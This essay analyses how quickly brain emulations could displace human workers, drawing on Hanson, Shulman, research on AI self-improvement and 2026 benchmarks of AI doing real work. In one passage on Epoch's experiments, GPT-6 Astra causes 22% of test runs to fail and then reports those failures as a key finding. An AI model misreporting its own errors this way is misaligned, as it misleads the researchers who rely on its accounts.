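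Restrepo's equations can also give a rough date for when workers' share of income must fall below half. In an economy that already has AGI, this happens once total computing power exceeds the amount needed to replace every human worker. He puts a brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and the world's at 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. Replacing 3.5 billion workers would require world capacity to double 15 to 22 times. If it doubled every seven months, that would take nine to 13 years from 2023, provided the method for building the machines was ready by then. If the method arrived later, the hardware for most of the changeover would already exist.

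### What each figure measures

The estimates look closer to one another than they are, because they start and stop at different events.

| Estimate | Length | What happens in that time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, line of jobs | 4 years | Machines go from 25% to 75% of job types | Economic model |
| Hanson, simplest model | 11 months | Machines go from no pay for work to half of it | Calculated from the model's equations |
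| Hanson, growth eras | 6 years | World growth first visibly speeds up, then exceeds all earlier growth | Extrapolation |
| Hanson, 2004 essay | 5 years | The change goes from barely noticeable to overwhelming | Extrapolation |
| IEEE Spectrum | 3 years | World growth first visibly speeds up, then reaches one doubling a year | Extrapolation |
| Hanson, talk on *The Age of Em* | 10 years or less | The economy shifts to doubling every month | Extrapolation |
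| Hanson, 2023 workshop | Less than 10 years | The age of emulations begins | Not stated in the summary |
| Korinek and Suh | 5 or 20 years | Machines become able to do all tasks | Assumed |

Only the two results from Hanson's economic model track how much of the work machines do, and both leave out the time needed to build the machines. The extrapolations include every delay that slowed earlier shifts, but they measure the growth of the whole economy. That growth could speed up dramatically some time after emulations start to earn most of the wages, or it could speed up before then if ordinary AI raises it first.

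Hanson also used each method to support the other. In the paper on machine intelligence, he answered the objection that 45% growth is absurd by citing his historical projection. In the paper on growth eras, he cited the machine-intelligence model to show that very fast growth is possible. This support is weaker than it appears, because the economy doubles every 18 months in the model but about every two weeks in the preferred projection. An emulation workforce would take more than 30 years to grow from 1,000 to 3.5 billion workers at the first rate, and about ten months at the second.

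## Could emulations speed up their own spread?

"Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman's guest post in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, makes the main case that emulations could speed up their own spread. Suppose a project has just produced its first profitable emulation, and one of the people it scanned is an engineer who helped design the emulation. Running another copy of her now costs the project less than hiring somebody with her skills. A new recruit would need months to learn the design, which the copy already knows. The copy could also study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, and the project could then run as many copies of her with that knowledge as it had computers for.

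Shulman also argued that a few thousand human researchers of uneven ability must have been making emulations cheaper at a good pace by the time any emulation was profitable. A much larger workforce of copies of the best researchers should then make faster progress, even if the remaining improvements were harder to find.

### Shulman's equation

Shulman's model has three quantities:

- **s** is the research done so far, measured in researcher-years.
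- **h** is the amount of hardware the project has.
- **e** is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project therefore has h × e emulated researchers at work, and each of them adds one researcher-year to the total every year:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Efficiency, e, depends on s because research lets each emulation run on less hardware. The same hardware can then run more emulated researchers, who do more research. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run, so the outcome depends on how much efficiency each further year of research adds.

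Suppose 5,000 people spent ten years on the design, or 50,000 researcher-years, and the project now runs 100,000 emulated researchers. The table shows what happens if efficiency grows more slowly than total researcher-years, in proportion to them, or faster.

| Efficiency grows with | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Twentyfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of research | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 19 years |
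| Research, in proportion | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| The square of research | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months | 5 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after six months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth first.

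In the proportional case, efficiency doubles when the project has repeated all the research ever done on emulations. The time this takes is

doubling time = 0.69 × s / (h × e)

With 100,000 emulated researchers, that is 0.69 × 50,000 / 100,000, or about four months. With only 1,000, it is about 35 years.

Shulman thought steady doubling would require an unlikely match between efficiency and hardware. He expected improvement to slow to a crawl with much less hardware and to explode with ten times more. Strictly, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling in the proportional case, and ten times as much makes each doubling ten times faster. But in practice a doubling every 35 years is a crawl, and one every four months would look like an explosion.

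### How much sooner emulations would become cheap

A project could afford 100,000 emulated researchers only after the cost of running them had fallen far below today's level. A budget of $100 billion a year, twice what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026, would pay for fewer than 300 emulations on present-day chips, at $350 million a year each. The same budget would pay for 100,000 once each emulation cost $1 million a year. If each copy worked around the clock, the same amount of research would cost about a fifth as much.

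The next table shows how long running costs would take to fall from $1 million to $50,000, the median wage in the earlier examples. It assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to research, chip prices halve every two years, and the project spends the same amount on hardware each year. In the top row, nobody improves the software.

| Emulated researchers at the start | Yearly cost of their hardware | Time to fall to $50,000 |
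|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.6 years |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 7 years |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | 3.9 years |
| 100,000 | $100 billion | 1.1 years |

Research by emulations could therefore remove most of the wait for median break-even, but only with spending on the scale of the largest AI companies. Shulman suggested that a project could raise money by having fast emulations create books, games and music, then selling these online without revealing who made them. That might pay for the 1,000 researchers, but probably not for the 100,000.

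A long wait between the first working emulation and the first profitable one would weaken the feedback. James Miller, another guest in the debate, pointed out that a group with $300 million would do better to rent a computer than to buy one. It could rent perhaps $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, which might be long enough to prove that an emulation worked, even one that ran at a tenth of human speed. Miller expected governments to put trillions of dollars into research after that. If human researchers had done 500,000 researcher-years of work instead of 50,000 before emulations became profitable, 100,000 emulated researchers would need three and a half years to double efficiency instead of four months.

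### Would the leader have an advantage?

Hanson replied that Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a company whose product sells for more than it costs to make gets rich, but wealth does not make it better at research, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its emulated researchers wholesale while everyone else paid retail. Hanson answered that the cost of using your own emulation is the revenue it would have earned elsewhere. If an emulated engineer costs $200,000 a year to run and other companies would pay $500,000 for her services, keeping her for research costs $500,000, the same as a rival would pay to hire her. He added that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, companies would join together in huge cooperatives, but conglomerates usually do worse than smaller firms.

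Shulman answered that at first only the leader would know how to make a cost-effective emulation, so its research money would achieve much more than anyone else's. Selling emulations would risk revealing the method, and competition would then drive down prices. The leader might eventually earn more by keeping its emulations to improve the design.

Hanson's calculation is correct if the leader can rent out any number of engineers at $500,000. A company with no competitors could not, because each extra engineer would lower the fee for all the others. Beyond some number, renting out one more engineer would add only about $200,000 to the company's income, which is what the engineer costs to run. At that point, an extra researcher costs the leader $200,000 and a rival $500,000. The leader would have a similar advantage while waiting for permission to sell. It would lose the advantage once several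 companies offered emulated engineers.

Miller thought a rival with worse emulations could still keep up, because investors who expected it to make a profit eventually would provide all the money it needed, even though the leader got more from each dollar. Shulman accepted this only where lenders could count on repayment and had no reason to fear that a government would seize the company.

Miller's point also depends on how fast the leader improves. Suppose a rival takes a year to raise money and get its researchers running. If the leader's efficiency doubles every three years, it becomes only about 26% more efficient in that year. If its efficiency doubles every four months, it becomes about eight times as efficient. Yudkowsky, who called runaway self-improvement "FOOM", joked that a slow enough FOOM would look just like an investment opportunity.

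Most of this exchange is about who would lead, which has little effect on how long the changeover takes. An emulated engineer who finds a way to halve running costs brings median break-even closer whether she works for the company that made her or for a rival. Hanson expected owners to use fast emulations to improve emulation software and chips, and thought this would soon speed up the whole economy.

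Secrecy, however, could slow the spread of emulations. If ten companies hide their results from one another, they may pay for the same discovery ten times. A leading company that held back sales to improve its design would also delay the start of the changeover, as would a secret government project.

Hanson's historical example is evidence against rapid improvement by any small group. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became dramatically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

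Unlike Engelbart, however, an emulation project could copy its engineers, and 100,000 of them would be a large community of builders. That community might still lack variety, because copies of one engineer could all overlook the same idea. The project would also have few users to learn from until emulations were doing ordinary jobs.

### What AI research suggests

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so economists have begun to estimate how strong this feedback is. They measure it with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below. The three cases in the first table correspond to r values of one half, one and two.

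Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company gets no new hardware. The report gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

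In the report's central case, little of this comes from feedback. The new researchers make software progress eight times faster as soon as they start work, and r begins at 1.2. Under the report's formula, each doubling then takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress slows as the software approaches its limits. The eightfold jump is a guess from a range of two to 32, based partly on surveys of a few AI researchers.

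Newer estimates of r are not far from one either. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), blamed the disagreement among experts on a lack of strong evidence. Their central estimates for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), calculated that if AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They warned that the true r could be lower, because hardware grew quickly in the years the data cover and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on that growth.

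Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two conditions for runaway progress. AI systems must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and they must become cheaper to run quickly enough. Each condition is measured by a number, and progress eventually slows if either is below one. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations.

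Emulations would largely meet the first condition from the start. A working emulation of an engineer could do all of that engineer's desk work, so human researchers would not slow the rest of the work. For present-day AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each one-point gain on a common index of AI ability has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared, below the 15% required for self-sustaining acceleration. But unlike emulations, AI systems did only part of the research in that period. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

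AI researchers could be far more numerous than emulated ones, though. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could do the work of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. djbinder's central estimate is that all the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,200 emulations. An emulation project couldn't run millions of researchers until hardware became much cheaper.

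Whether r is slightly above or below one hardly matters for the changeover. It determines whether progress keeps accelerating or eventually fades, but running costs need to fall only twentyfold, from $1 million to $50,000. In the example with 100,000 emulated researchers and fixed hardware, a twentyfold gain takes 1.3 years if r is 1.07. It takes 2.5 years if r is 0.83, the lowest central estimate in Tadepalli's comparison of published results, which comes from computer chess. With 1,000 researchers, both times would be a hundred times longer.

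Still, r is probably lower for emulations than for AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some software innovations in AI help only when developers train larger models. An emulated brain stays the same size, so its developers could not make those gains. Forethought also made an estimate that counts only reductions in the compute needed to run a model, which is the closest to what emulations need. That estimate was between one and two, but it includes gains from distillation, which would not preserve a particular person.

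### Experiments need hardware and time

Researchers also need to run experiments, and a larger workforce does not automatically get more computers to run them on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard economic formula. If R is the speed of research compared with today, L the amount of thinking and K the computing power, both also compared with today, then

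R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below zero, adding researchers without adding computers can speed up research only to a limit. One estimate from American manufacturing is −0.4, which would limit research to about six times its present speed. At −0.2, the limit would be 32 times.

The essay argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research because more efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments, and researchers can often learn from small ones. It suggests a value between −0.2 and zero, and gives a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

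Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the effect directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Thinking could readily replace computing power in their baseline model, but hardly at all when they assumed that experiments must keep growing along with the largest AI models.

Emulation research would avoid that second problem, because an experiment on a whole brain never has to get bigger, and every saving in running costs makes the next experiment cheaper. But the experiments could not be small either. To learn how a shortcut affected a lawyer's judgment, developers would have to emulate the lawyer's whole brain. These trials would use the same machines as the emulated researchers. If each researcher needed nine test copies, researchers would get only a tenth of the hardware, and the four-month doubling in Shulman's model would take three and a half years.

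Time would be harder to save than hardware. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round of the feedback loop takes a fixed time, however large the improvements become. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. For AI, it includes training runs that can last three months or more, while for emulations it would include watching test copies for signs of madness.

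If each six-month round of trials halved the running cost, cutting it twentyfold would take a little over two years, no matter how many researchers the project had. If the test copies ran at five times human speed, which is about the fastest that the hardware in djbinder's essay allows, it would take about five months.

Ord also points out that models like these describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence does not. That description fits an emulation project that only cuts costs. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion even in AI, which can grow in both number and intelligence.

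### How much would be left to improve?

Because an emulation has to remain the same person, its developers might run out of improvements sooner than an AI company would. Forethought guesses that the first AI able to do all AI research could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. The easy gains Hanson describes would make emulations perhaps a thousand times more efficient, which is about ten doublings.

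In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Suppose a lower limit left room for only ten doublings, the first doubling took four months, and everything else kept Forethought's central values. By the same formula, the first five doublings would take just over a year and a half, and the last five would take three and a half years. Running costs would still fall from $1 million to $50,000 in less than a year and a half.

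The feedback would be much weaker if computers were the last technology to arrive, since few easy savings would remain. If better software could cut costs only eightfold once emulations became profitable, it would bring the cost from $1 million down to $125,000, and any further fall would have to come from cheaper chips. With chip prices halving every two years, reaching $50,000 would take at least 2.6 years, even if emulated researchers found every software improvement on the first day. They could also try to design better chips, but these would still have to wait for factories, as Chan and colleagues note.

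## What changes if AI already does much of the work?

Hanson's scenario assumes that people still do most mental work when the first emulations arrive. In *The Age of Em*, he expected other kinds of AI to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" by then. He argued in a post on Overcoming Bias that, at past rates of progress, a typical branch of AI would need two to four centuries to match human abilities. Recent demonstrations had impressed many people, but he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive at the time.

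AI has since improved far faster than that. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard when the test came out, and 15.8% within a year. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026.

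Unlike those projects, though, most jobs are not self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests would not mean AI could do whole professions. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements, and a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that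 none of six models met the employee standard.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and leaves out physical work and most jobs. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course from 1941, and it produced something he thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed this in minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

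AI is ahead of most people at some tasks and well behind at others, so no single figure describes its progress. For desk work, however, "less than halfway" already looks wrong, and even Schons's optimistic date for the first emulation, the late 2040s, leaves two more decades for AI to improve. Still, people may well keep most of their jobs for the next few years. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecaster in each of five groups, including economists and AI company employees, expected only small declines in labor force participation by 2030.

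### A lower price to beat

The earlier break-even calculations compared an emulation's cost with a human wage, but for any task that AI does well enough, an employer would compare it with the cost of AI. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Fable 5.2's price as $8 for every million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $40 for every million it writes. An AI agent that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 in an hour would therefore cost $12 an hour. An emulation on today's chips would cost $40,000 an hour. If that cost halved every two years, it would take about 15 years to fall to a senior knowledge worker's $200 an hour and about 23 years to fall to $12.

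*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) notes that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, so emulations would have to compete with even cheaper models for those tasks.

The price of AI is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline slows with time after a score is first reached, but after two years the cost is still falling 4.7-fold a year. Emulation costs would fall about 4.5-fold a year if hardware kept improving at its recent pace and emulation software improved as fast as language models have. Even at that optimistic rate, emulations would not catch up with AI on cost for tasks that AI could already do.

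The cost of finished work may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. Adjusted for quality, posted AI prices halved about every 11 months, a much slower decline than in Roodman and Bye. If the cost of a finished task stayed level, emulations could eventually undercut AI, but employers would have to wait the full 23 years in the example.

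For tasks that AI can't do, emulations would still have to cost less than human workers, whose wages might rise. If AI did nine-tenths of an accountant's work, one accountant could finish the work of ten and might earn more than accountants do now. But the other nine would compete for the same job, which would push the wage down. At the usual rate of decline, the cost of emulation would halve every two years, so an emulated accountant would break even two years sooner if the wage doubled and two years later if it halved.

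### Chips and workplaces already set up for AI

AI companies have already bought tens of millions of chips that could also run emulations, and they may need fewer emulations than the earlier estimates assumed. Matching today's whole workforce would take 700 million machines, but if AI did nine-tenths of the work, 70 million could do the rest. If the stock started at 10 million machines and doubled every year, it would reach 70 million in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years to reach 700 million.

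However, those chips can also run AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, reports an estimate that up to nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. Today's AI chips could run only about 2,200 emulations, so each emulation would tie up hardware that could run hundreds of thousands of agents. A large stock of chips would make emulations cheap only if AI left some of it idle, because as agents became more useful, their owners could pay more for chips, which would raise the rent an emulation had to earn.

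Employers who were used to AI would probably adopt emulations faster. Many firms already send work to AI agents as files and check the results, and an emulation could take over an agent's instructions and access rights. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A fast emulation would also have fewer slow human colleagues to wait for. Hanson gave such waiting as one reason to expect early emulations to be less productive.

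This familiarity would help AI just as much. An employer satisfied with its AI agents would have no reason to replace them with more expensive emulations. If it did switch, it could switch back as soon as a better AI model came out.

### How AI could change the arrival date

AI should help most with the brain emulation tasks that people can specify exactly. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Checking a brain map for mistakes is one such well-defined task. The latest fruit fly map took 44 years of human labor for 166,700 neurons. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take almost 23 million years of labor. Ten million AI agents that checked neurons at human speed around the clock could finish in about six months.

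Other steps depend on physical equipment. The cheaper of djbinder's two scanning methods would need 16,000 microscopes running for a year, however quickly AI processed the images. To build cell models, laboratories have to grow neurons, stimulate them and wait for them to change. AI could help design those experiments, but it remains weak at this kind of work. In Epoch's test, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

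If AI eventually overcame that weakness, it might work out the rules for neurons suddenly, when computers were already plentiful. The first human emulation could then follow a convincing mouse emulation in roughly the time needed to scan a human brain. People might have a year or two to prepare instead of decades, or almost no time if a laboratory already had a suitable scan.

AI could also delay emulations by removing the commercial reason to make them. If AI did the same work for less, investors could not recover the cost of a multibillion-dollar scan from employers. Somebody might still pay for other reasons, such as the hope of preserving their own mind, so the first working emulation could be built even if no later one ever became profitable.

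### Would emulations win work back from AI?

In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says he expects emulations to take back many of the tasks that software will have taken from people by then. Software can replace people at a task even if brains use a better method, because computers keep improving and human brains do not. Emulations would run on the same hardware as AI, which would remove this advantage. Hanson also thinks that brains integrate their skills far better than ordinary software, which engineers build from separate modules. Modular programs are smaller and quicker to build, but they become hard to maintain sooner. He expects that, for a long time, making software as good as brains at what brains do best would take unrealistically large investments.

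Some of the evidence from 2026 supports Hanson. AI's remaining weaknesses include deciding what matters and noticing its own mistakes, both of which draw on many skills at once. Emulated workers would be copies of exceptional people, whom he compares to Olympic gold medalists and heads of state, so an AI system that matched a typical freelancer could still fall well short of them.

But running on the same kind of chip does not make the costs equal. An emulated expert at $40,000 an hour would have to be worth more than 3,000 AI agents at $12 an hour each. Hanson's argument is much stronger if emulating a brain takes only 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's estimate for matching a brain's abilities. An emulation would then need about 15 H100 chips and cost $30 an hour, and many employers would pay the extra $18 for better judgment. Hanson's contrast between emulations and modular software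 is also weaker now that developers train one large network to do many kinds of work. In his tests, Mollick had a single model write games, plan a business and teach poetry.

Some critics doubt that emulations would be the best choice even if today's AI did not exist. In the comments on a 2016 Econlib post, one reader asked whether anybody expected an emulation of the world's best taxi driver to run driverless cars. Another thought developers would experiment on copies of the best minds to learn what made them intelligent, then remove whatever made them human. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that employers would choose robot-like people to copy, so emulations would differ only modestly from general AI. If he is right, employers would choose between the two mostly on price, and AI is far cheaper.

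Hanson argues that developers couldn't quickly turn emulations into better AI, because a brain is like another programmer's tangled code, which is very hard to learn from. He doubts that inspecting brains would even double the speed of AI progress relative to other fields. The difficulty of learning from brains is a good reason to expect emulations to keep a lead over AI if they arrive first, but it would not help them overtake existing AI.

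### How long could emulations stay ahead?

Other critics told Hanson that even if emulations came first, AI would overtake them within hours. He replied with an example in which emulations arrive halfway through three centuries of AI progress. At the old pace, the economy would double ten times in the remaining 150 years, once every 15 years. If emulations made the economy double every month, and AI research sped up by the same factor, AI would reach human ability after ten months. The emulations would run so fast that those months would feel like centuries to them.

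The critics imagined a million copies of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, finishing the work in a fraction of a second. Hanson pointed out that these copies would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, far more than an early emulation economy could afford. He added that in some fields economists have measured, progress grows with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 times as many researchers would make only about ten times as much progress.

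These are reasonable answers, but the ten-month figure depends on AI still being 150 years behind. If it were only five years behind, the economy would need a third of a doubling before AI caught up. That would take ten days by Hanson's formula, or four months if an automated economy doubled in about a year, as Binder estimates.

Few people expect emulations to arrive before AGI built from scratch. Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that they will. In 2024, 71 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

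### Could emulations still earn most of the pay?

In his post on competition with software, Hanson wrote that his scenario would still be "pretty relevant" even if emulations collected only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. In *The Age of Em*, he had put the chance that his analysis would usefully describe the future at no less than 5%, but in the post he raised his estimate to 80%.

Emulations would have to earn much more than 10% of world income to dominate the economy. Workers receive about half of the world's income today, so 10% of world income would be about 20% of all pay for work. Hanson could be right about the relevance of his book even if the changeover to emulations never finished.

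Suppose AI received 60% of all pay for work and people received the other 40%. Emulations that replaced every remaining human worker but took none of AI's share would receive only 40%. To pass 50%, they would also have to take more than a sixth of AI's share. If payments for AI did not count as pay for work, however, emulations could meet the definition of dominance by replacing most human workers, even while doing only a small part of the world's work.

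Emulations might also do a minority of tasks but earn most of the pay, because the tasks AI does cheaply would bring in little money. In Korinek and Suh's simulated economy, human workers at first do a minority of tasks but receive most of the income. Emulations that took over those tasks could earn a large share of pay while the hardware to run them was scarce. As hardware became more plentiful, the emulations' owners would make more copies until pay fell close to running costs. AI would also keep improving at the same tasks.

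Hanson's main reply is that AI will improve gradually. He thinks it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find an insight that suddenly lets software do almost everything, and he argues that without such a breakthrough, emulations will find plenty of work whenever they arrive. He has been partly right, since several companies have reached similar ability through a series of improvements. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. For emulations to earn more than half of all pay in the late 2040s or later, AI would probably have to stall well before then, or emulations would have to need far less hardware than most researchers expect.
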